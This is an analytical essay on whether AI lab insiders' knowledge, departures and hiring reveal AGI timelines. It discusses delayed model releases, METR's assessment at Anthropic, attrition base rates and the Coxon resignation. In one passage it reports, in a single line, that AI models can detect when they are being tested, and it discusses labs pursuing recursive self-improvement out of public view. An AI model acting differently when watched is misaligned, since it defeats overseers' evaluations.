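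Shlegeris says he is not very sure of this guess. The median view among the lab staff he asked was similar, but he had not done a proper survey and hoped somebody would. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears industry rumours, including some that sound to him like leaks of important secrets. The 2.5 months are what working at a lab would add to what he already knows, so insiders must have a larger advantage over someone who only reads the news.

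Shlegeris's estimate was about knowledge that would help him make AI go well, which includes more than timelines. He thought the most valuable private knowledge for this purpose was about safety work, such as how labs train a model's character and what tends to go wrong. He ranked knowledge of what models can do second and knowledge of technical methods last. Someone who only wanted to forecast when AGI will arrive would care more about those last two, so their estimate could be higher or lower.

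Seeing 2.5 months ahead can also change a forecast by much more than 2.5 months. For example, someone who had seen the first quarter of 2026 in advance could have made most of the AI Futures Project's year-and-a-half revision early. Seeing a quiet quarter in advance would have changed a forecast very little.

### How long labs keep models to themselves

The longest known delays between developing a model and releasing it happened a few years ago. Shlegeris notes that OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, about seven months before releasing the model. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. It existed under the name Q* by November 2023 and came out in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and o1 was much better than its predecessors in some areas.

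More recently, Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally, though it had not released the model. In 2025, OpenAI likewise announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported in August that this model would stay unreleased for months. Forecasters need to know that a capability exists more than they need to be able to use it.

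These delays are not strictly comparable. GPT-4 needed further training and testing when its seven months began, whereas Anthropic's staff were already working with Mythos. Even so, Shlegeris thinks labs now release models sooner because they face more competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counted the delay to Mythos among the company's commercially costly decisions, in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

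Labs still had unreleased models in late 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 9 November, a chart of Anthropic's progress includes several models that the company was using internally but had not released. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that argument no longer worked once the internal models were included.

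Labs also keep methods secret, and some of those secrets would have improved forecasts. According to Shlegeris, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. He also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that just doing more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. That was a reason to expect AGI later, so forecasters can't assume that labs' secrets would shorten timelines.

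Shlegeris doubts that labs have many such secrets now, partly because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. But some of these developers probably train on the outputs of closed models, which lets them catch up without discovering the labs' methods. Epoch AI's figure also compares open models with the frontier labs' released closed models, so it doesn't measure how far ahead the labs' best unreleased work is.

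### What insiders miss

People inside the labs have failed to foresee some of the biggest events in AI. Shlegeris writes that the response to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. They had access to the product but misjudged how the public would react. Most people, including staff at American labs, also seem to have expected much less of V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The important facts about V3 were at DeepSeek, outside the American labs.

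An employee has inside information about only one lab and, like outsiders, has to wait for news of the others. Some labs follow rumours about their rivals closely, but they make mistakes. Shlegeris has heard that while OpenAI was keeping its work on reasoning models quiet, it wrongly assumed that the other labs already knew about the technique.

Labs also restrict information internally, so employees don't have access to everything. Shlegeris, an outside researcher, guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway between his own and the chief executive's. Salespeople and recruiters presumably know less than technical employees. So when someone leaves a lab and issues a warning, it matters which team they were on and how recently.

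Staff can be unreliable sources even on matters they see every day. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey was little help in judging the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

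### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got a much closer look from August to October 2026, when its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

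The episode gives some idea of how much inside access adds. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had already published an estimated speed-up of about 1.7 times, and that including its recent internal models raised this to about 1.9. A reader who believed the published figure would therefore have learned little from the new one. But METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

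Mowshowitz thinks they should not have been so surprised, because people at the labs had been saying loudly that what they knew pointed to short timelines. This is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored those statements. But a lab has reasons to exaggerate its progress, and outsiders could not check its claims. Much of what METR gained was the ability to test a claim Anthropic had already made in public.

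Anthropic was also more definite in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2.

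*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Someone with full access would know more than the public but could still be wrong by a wide margin.

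### Similar views of today, different views of 2030

Lab staff expect much faster progress than the public does, though secret knowledge may not be the reason. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, asked both groups whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among staff who responded, 91% expected it, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

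In August 2026, researchers surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 AI company staff, mostly with the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but differed mainly about where it was going, according to a Korean summary of the study on the PyTorchKR forum (2026). If staff were relying mainly on secret knowledge of stronger models, we would expect them to rate present-day AI much higher than the public did. The similarity suggests that a general outlook accounts for much of the gap, although staff may also have private information about the trend, such as results from experiments on the next generation of models.

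Some of that outlook probably comes from daily work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers report that by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. This experience is a real reason to expect rapid progress, but most of it isn't secret, because an outside programmer who uses the released models all day can have much of it too.

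A lead of a few months also seems too short to explain the size of the gap. If staff were ahead of the public only because they saw the evidence 2.5 months early, public opinion in November should have roughly matched staff opinion in August. A jump from 39% to 91% in one season would be extraordinary. The public is much less informed than Shlegeris, so its lag must be longer than his, but well-informed outsiders such as the superforecasters also expect AGI much later than lab leaders do.

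Insiders also disagree with each other. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If the labs' private evidence were decisive, their staff would agree more. An outsider who hears from one alarmed employee learns how that employee interprets the evidence, but colleagues with the same access may interpret it differently.

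### Who goes to work at a lab

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a frontier lab. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away might still join for the salary, but would have less reason to choose a lab over a bank. People who expect it soon may also want to help build it or make it safe, or expect the company's shares to become very valuable. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as built around the fear that AI could end humanity, so it should attract these people especially strongly. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was already working on the implications of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

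This is a selection effect, and odds show how strong it would have to be. If believers are *k* times as likely as non-believers to end up at the lab, then

odds of belief among staff = odds of belief among potential recruits × *k*

In Anthropic's surveys, 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Those are odds of 0.64 (0.39 ÷ 0.61) and 10.1 (0.91 ÷ 0.09). If selection from the general public explained the whole difference, people who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up at Anthropic, which seems high. But Anthropic recruits many of its staff from people who already work with AI, and they are probably more optimistic than the public. If 70% of them expected the discovery (a made-up figure), their odds would be 2.3, and those who expected it would need to be only a little over four times as likely as the rest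 to end up at Anthropic.

Selection could therefore produce a large gap even if nobody learned anything new after being hired. A forecaster who treats staff opinion as a summary of secret evidence would then double-count the public reasons staff already had for believing in AGI. Selection is probably weaker than it used to be, because the labs now hire many people for ordinary commercial jobs and pay well enough to attract sceptics. But people who become sceptical after joining may leave, which would strengthen selection.

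The best way to separate selection from knowledge is to see whether the same people change their minds once they have access. A lab could ask new employees for their forecasts in their first week and again a year later, and compare the changes with those of similar people outside. So far there is little evidence of this kind. Shlegeris knows some lab employees whose views on the risk of misaligned AI changed moderately because of what they learned inside, and others who report no big change. METR's evaluators, who had not chosen to work for Anthropic, came away expecting faster progress than before. Inside knowledge therefore seems to change people's views, but by less than the difference between staff and public opinion would suggest. Judging whether it also makes their forecasts more accurate requires looking at their track record.

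### If one lab pulls ahead

Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition pushes labs to release models quickly, but thinks it may later grow a great deal. If one lab's AI speeds up its research so much that its rivals fall well behind, the lab can keep its customers without releasing its best model. It can then use that model to build the next one while the public gets something weaker. If this continues, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors with little human help. Most of that could happen before outsiders see any of the models involved.

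A delay also hides more when progress is faster. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, 2.5 months now contain about as much progress as five months did in 2024. A seven-month delay, like GPT-4's, would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate.

Outsiders may also learn less from what the labs do release. Shlegeris points out that a finished product, such as a coding agent, reveals less about the underlying model than direct access would, and tends to be more profitable. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that labs can run their own models with far more computing power than customers can. The same model can therefore do more inside the lab than outside. Shlegeris also worries that gossip would stop just when it mattered most. Resignations and job advertisements would then be relatively more valuable as evidence, though non-disparagement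 agreements could keep former staff from explaining why they left.

Reporting laws only slightly narrow the gap between what insiders and the public know. Under California's SB 53, as Shlegeris describes it, labs must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. Forecasters don't automatically see these reports, which cover risks rather than the date of AGI. Even if the reports were public, they could come too late to help, because Shlegeris thinks insiders are less than three months ahead of the public.

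Anthropic has voluntarily gone further, publishing figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Figures like these would be better evidence for a forecaster than almost any resignation, particularly if outsiders verified them and other labs published the same ones. But Anthropic can stop publishing them at any time, and a lab that had pulled far ahead would have the strongest reasons to stop.

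## What does it show when researchers leave an AI company?

In early August 2024, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the work of turning raw language models into usable assistants, left for Anthropic. Peter Deng, the vice president of consumer product, also left, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, began a sabbatical planned to last until the end of the year. Tangermann's *Why Are OpenAI's Most Prominent Employees Leaving?* quotes the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who wrote that the three departures "would be inconceivable if AGI or even just major profitability were close". Marcus also predicted that investors would lose confidence and that August 2024 would be remembered as the month the generative AI bubble burst.

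*Major shifts at OpenAI spark skepticism about impending AGI timelines*, Kowatek's repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes a reasonable question from the AI developer Benjamin de Kraker: why would you leave a company if you held equity in it and were pretty sure it would develop AGI within a year or two?

A month after Schulman left, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of the reasoning model it had kept secret since 2023. By October it had raised another $6.6 billion, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, and GPT-5 followed in August 2025. So the bubble did not burst, and OpenAI had not run out of ideas. Schulman presumably knew about the reasoning work when he left.

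In fairness to Marcus, AI still could not do most economically valuable work two years after the exits, so de Kraker's "one or two years" would have been too soon. But most forecasters in 2024 already thought that was too soon, without relying on Schulman's resignation as evidence.

Another problem with the argument is that Schulman went to Anthropic, which was trying to build much the same thing. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend, and to get back to hands-on technical work. His move might show that he thought less of OpenAI than he used to, but he could still have expected Anthropic to build AGI. Departures from one company are weak evidence about AGI in general unless people are leaving the field.

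Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from an overlapping set of departures. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed him about the safety researchers who had left that year, including Schulman. Kokotajlo could not speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready to handle it.

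The essay *Is OpenAI OK?* offers an explanation that has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. It argues that OpenAI's early lead came from a few people with unusually good taste in research, that most of them had left, and that the company might decline for years while its finances looked better and better. If that were right, another lab would reach AGI first. The record since is mixed. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, but by August 2026 Brockman was rebuilding its leadership, hoping to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports.

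### Google's turn

In August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would give up daily control of Google DeepMind, which he co-founded, to become the lab's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. On the same day Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said he was leaving after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with several well-known colleagues. The new company aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* called the moves the "clearest institutional evidence yet" that the people who build AI see something extraordinary coming.

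Axios had some grounds for this. Hassabis had already said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and his new job was to focus on the future of AGI. Discovery Loop planned to use its automated research system on its own AI first. Lilian Weng had recently left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

Marcus's argument that people wouldn't leave a company about to build AGI fits Dean at least as well as it fits Schulman. Dean was Google's chief scientist and left after 27 years at the company. Anyone who found the argument persuasive in 2024 should have concluded in 2026 that AGI had moved further away.

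In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), three current and two former employees gave more ordinary reasons for the run of exits, including rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the race, poor morale and the attraction of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish papers. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Most of these reasons could apply just as well if AGI were thirty years away.

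The project Dean and his colleagues left to pursue is more informative than their departure. People start a company to automate AI research if they think they can solve the problem within the several years that a start-up's money might last. They are less likely to start one if they expect Google to solve it in six months, because a new company has to hire people and build its systems first. (Google is backing their company, Discovery Loop, and supplying computing power, which shortens that delay.) So the venture suggests that its founders expect automated research to take years rather than months or decades. Founders tend to be optimists, though, and investors were keen on this idea. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a similar one.

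### What changed for the person who left

Almost everyone who resigned from a lab over AGI already believed in AGI when they joined, so their resignations are mainly evidence about what changed afterwards, which is often their opinion of the company.

Kokotajlo is a clear example, because his reasons for leaving OpenAI concerned who was in charge. He already took AGI seriously when he joined in 2022, and he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly when AGI came. He told Goldman that his worries about its culture predated November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. The removal of three safety-minded board members then "sort of sealed the deal".

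Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team meant to work out how to control superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He said that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, which suggests that he objected more to how OpenAI was building AGI than to anyone building it. William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, said he quit because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI".

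Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added, according to Obsolete's account of his exit, that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. One reason he gave for leaving was that OpenAI limited what he could publish. A company can be unready for something that is ten years away, so his statement doesn't necessarily mean that AGI is imminent.

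A resignation over safety suggests that the person thinks AGI could come fairly soon, since someone sure that it was fifty years away would be unlikely to quit over how a company might handle it. But most of the person's colleagues think the same, and forecasters can learn that from surveys, so these resignations add only a little evidence about timelines.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a reason for leaving that bears much more directly on timelines. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and said he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. The change in his forecast is the relevant evidence, and it would have been just as informative if he had announced it and stayed at Google.

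Ilya Sutskever's departure shows how readily people assume that a hidden discovery lies behind a resignation. After Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, helped to remove Altman in 2023, "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's secret at the time of the board crisis was o1, which was a long way from AGI. Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence, which soon raised $1 billion, or $100 million per employee (Fortune, 2024). Starting a new company would have been odd if he believed OpenAI was close to building AGI.

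Researchers who leave over a disagreement about research direction may think that the main approach has stalled, which is a reason to expect AGI later, or that a better one is within reach, which is a reason to expect it sooner. Jerry Tworek, who had led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Their old employers' progress also depends on whether they were right. When Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue an alternative to language models, forecasters learned almost nothing new about his timeline, because he had been saying for years that AGI was decades away.

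Researchers also change companies for money. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists pay and pre-IPO shares among the reasons for moves of this kind, along with access to computing power and freedom to choose a technical approach. It adds that some researchers think their expertise will command a premium only until AI can do more of the work itself, so they want to cash in now. That motive depends on timelines, but people who think AI companies are overvalued should be in as much of a hurry, and an outsider who sees someone take a huge offer can't tell which belief led them to take it.

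Exhaustion and illness aren't evidence about AI timelines. Brockman wrote that his sabbatical was his "first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI 9 years ago", and two years later he was involved at every level of the company. But people sometimes give a polite reason for leaving and omit the main one. Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role. Days later, news came out that she was joining OpenAI to work on self-improvement. Her stated reasons may still be true. A person's next job is usually better evidence than their stated reason for leaving, because it is harder to disguise.

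### The Coxon resignation

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the seven-post thread in which Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers played this down in the press while admitting their fear in private.

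Coxon thought many people at OpenAI kept building because they had not taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he thought, but they kept building because they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down. He thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

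Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to go public. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months and that employees' shares vest after six. Most earlier safety resigners had stayed long enough to collect theirs. Coxon also left the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), so he was not leaving for a better offer from a competitor. But he still had his OpenAI shares, and four months is not long to get to know a company. Some critics say he was there for six weeks, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

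Coxon was in a good position to know about timelines, because people who work on pretraining see the next generation of models early, whereas a policy adviser may not. Yet he said little that would help date AGI, and he described no unpublished result. He wrote that "superhuman systems" would come soon and that progress was not slowing, and he told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what competition would make it do later. His most concrete observation was that models can detect when someone is testing them, which the labs had already reported publicly.

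This resignation stood out because people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon up. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reports both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Five days after Coxon's thread, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,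 told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published similar worries two days before Coxon resigned, but he stayed in his job. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

Paddo argues that the replies from Anthropic staff turned one person's claim into a disclosure. That seems right, since the replies from Hubinger and Marks made it hard to doubt that Coxon had described his colleagues' beliefs fairly. But Hubinger's figure is a probability of extinction, and the timeline it implies depends on how likely he thinks sufficiently powerful AI would be to kill everyone. AI can't kill everyone by 2036 unless such AI exists by then, so his probability of its arriving by 2036 must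 also be above 10%. If he thought it had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, his figure would imply about a 50% chance of its arriving by 2036. If he thought that chance was one in two, his figure would imply only about 20%, which is roughly the probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives for AGI by 2039.

A safety resignation is weak evidence about AI timelines. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about how dangerous the technology is, and neither thinks the danger is remote. Yet one left Anthropic and the other stayed, and they differ over whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it. If people with much the same expectations about AI make opposite decisions about their jobs, outsiders can learn little about those expectations from the decision.

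By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril". Paddo attributes the larger audience to the colleagues' replies. Lichtenberg thinks the public was more receptive because opinion had turned against data centres since February, and points out that ideas can spread because they are already spreading, whether or not they are true. There was also some planning, since the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the thread went up. None of this makes Coxon's claims any more or less likely to be right, so the size of his audience shouldn't affect how much weight a forecaster gives his resignation.

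### How many exits to expect when nothing unusual is happening

News about departures rarely includes the number of people who could have left. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, by Obsolete's count. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies in August 2026. If a tenth of them left each year, about 40 would leave each week.

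The most widely quoted figures on how long lab staff stay come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It advertises its database of professional profiles as an advantage over other investors, so it benefits when its talent reports attract attention. It relied on what people put on LinkedIn. Zeki, which supplied the data for Nolan's article on DeepMind, also used public information and presumably wants to sell its data. Neither company had the labs' own records.

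| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Loss per year this implies | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | not given |

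The third column assumes people leave at a steady rate, so a lab that keeps 80% of its recruits for two years keeps about 89% for one. SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that the figures describe people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the labs were far smaller. SignalFire (2026) found about 9% attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies. That figure includes long-serving engineers, who tend to leave less often than recent recruits, so the labs' rates look fairly normal.

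Zeki's numbers allow a rough check on the SignalFire rates. If OpenAI's research staff nearly doubled in 2025 and 5.7 people joined for each one who left, departures were about 14% of average headcount that year. The same calculation gives about 4% for Anthropic. Both figures are lower than SignalFire's, but OpenAI's rate is higher than Anthropic's in both sources.

Some alarming departure statistics look ordinary as yearly rates. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only three of OpenAI's 11 founders were still there, a loss of 14% a year over nearly nine years. Nolan describes the AlphaFold team's losses as heavy, with 13 of the 29 people who wrote its best-known paper gone, but the paper came out in 2021, so the rate is about 11% a year.

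Other groups did shrink unusually fast. Obsolete looked up 29 of Brundage's OpenAI co-authors on papers from 2019 and 2020 and found only five still at the company in October 2024, a loss of around 30% a year. Several had left together to start Anthropic. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's AGI safety staff shrank even faster, from about 30 people to about 16 during 2024. At OpenAI's usual rate, roughly four of them would have left in eight months, but 14 did. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and was counting from outside, but his count would have to be far off for chance to explain the difference. The departures show that something had gone badly wrong between OpenAI and its safety researchers.

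To estimate how many *notable* exits are normal, suppose each of the four companies in the table has 50 people whose departure would make the technology news, such as founders, executives, heads of teams and famous researchers. (The 50 is a guess.) At the rates above, about 30 of these 200 people would leave each year, or one every 12 days.

A partial count suggests this is the right order of magnitude. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists 41 publicly reported moves from one frontier lab to another between January 2025 and late August 2026, or about 25 a year. The list is machine-generated and unreviewed, and other runs of the same search found between 14 and 46 moves. It also leaves out everyone who retired or founded a company, so the true number of notable exits could easily be above 30 a year. More than half of the 41 moves were to Meta, most of them during a hiring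 spree in the summer of 2025.

Clusters of departures are also normal. OpenAI's share of the 30 would be about nine a year. If those nine left at random times, nine years out of ten would have at least one month with two or more notable exits. OpenAI should therefore have a month like August 2024, which had two exits and a sabbatical, about once a year.

OpenAI lost seven senior people between the start of July and the middle of August 2026: Fidji Simo, its second in command; Brad Lightcap, its former chief operating officer; Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. At nine a year, about one would have left in that time, so seven departures need explaining. Axios reports that Simo had health problems and that Brockman was rebuilding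 the leadership ahead of a stock market listing. One source described the changes as an overdue clear-out of underperformers. Wired had also reported a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams.

Three weeks after that wave, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a generational leap. It had also released o1-preview a month after the 2024 exits. These cases show that a lab can lose several senior people shortly before making a large advance. But two cases are too few to suggest that departures predict breakthroughs, particularly when labs release something important every few months.

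Moves between labs seem to be some evidence of which lab is doing well. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. It conceded that some of this imbalance is expected when a fashionable start-up recruits from a larger, older organisation. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least three-fifths therefore kept building frontier AI, and their departures changed their employer more than the field's pace.

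### Why silence told outsiders so little

Until May 2024, outsiders could learn little when someone left OpenAI quietly. The company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned, often most of what the company had paid them. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Obsolete says OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019. The practice became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting at risk about 85% of his family's net worth, and told a journalist at Vox.

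Under those terms, employees who were happy with OpenAI and employees who were frightened by it would leave in much the same way, with a friendly farewell or none at all. Saunders left in February 2024 and declined to say why. Five months later, after the terms had become public, he compared the company to the Titanic. A forecaster who had assumed in March that he left contented would have been wrong, and nobody knows how many earlier departures from OpenAI were like his.

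The promise also distorted the evidence from people who did speak. Before the terms became public, most of the critics the public heard from could afford to lose the money, felt strongly enough to give it up or had never signed. Their views may have been more extreme than those of the colleagues who took the shares and kept quiet.

OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise. *Is OpenAI OK?* says that, as of July 2025, the company could still stop former staff from ever selling those shares, which could be nearly as good a reason to stay quiet. Coxon's thread suggests that the fear of speaking out has faded, since he attacked OpenAI in front of millions of people while holding its stock.

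When a well-known safety researcher leaves in 2026 and says nothing critical, it is therefore somewhat more reasonable than it was in 2023 to infer that they had no urgent complaint. The inference is still weak, because people want references, friends and future investors, and ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover what the labs are working on. Those agreements also help to explain why the warnings are so general. Coxon could say that he was afraid, but describing an unreleased model might have put him in breach of contract.

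### What would make an exit worth noticing

A departure is stronger evidence when the person loses money by leaving. A famous researcher who gives up shares in one lab and raises a billion dollars the next month has not sacrificed much. Kokotajlo and Coxon both took a real loss, though it supports their complaints about the companies more than it supports anything they said about timing.

A researcher's departure from the industry is more useful evidence than it looks, because it eliminates many other explanations. Someone who doesn't join another lab was not poached, did not leave for pre-IPO shares and probably did not fall out with colleagues over which technique to try next. Burnout and early retirement remain possible explanations, and they are becoming more common as lab employees get rich.

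The best evidence would come from several people leaving separately and giving the same specific reason. The departures of OpenAI's safety staff in 2024 came close to this. Kokotajlo said they were not coordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up", and several of them complained that the company was putting products ahead of safety. Leike's complaint about computing power was specific enough for reporters to check, and Fortune later found that his team never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised. Outsiders were right to take those exits as a sign of how OpenAI treated safety work.

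None of the departures described here is strong evidence about when AGI will arrive. Dean and his colleagues left together for the same company, so their exits count as one event. The researchers who resigned over safety mostly agree with one another, but about trust and danger rather than dates, and many of them held those views before they were hired. Hinton did change his mind about dates, but he is only one person.

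Forecasts should shorten if, for example, three researchers from different labs who aren't leaving for the same new company resign within a few weeks, and each says that AI at their lab has begun to choose and run useful experiments without them, years earlier than they expected. Forecasts should lengthen by about as much if three pretraining leads leave for university jobs and independently say that their last two big training runs disappointed them.

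## Do hiring plans and ordinary product lines show that AI companies expect slow progress?

Hiring plans ought to reveal more about timelines than resignations do, because a lab's leaders make them and can see all of its research. Leaders who expected AI to do most jobs within two years would presumably spend little on anything that takes longer than that to pay off. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both list more sales jobs than research jobs, and OpenAI sells advertising and is developing a consumer device. Sceptics conclude that the leaders don't believe their own forecasts.

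### What the labs advertise for

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) is an Epoch AI study of the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind had open in early March 2026. It found a sharp rise in go-to-market roles over the previous year.

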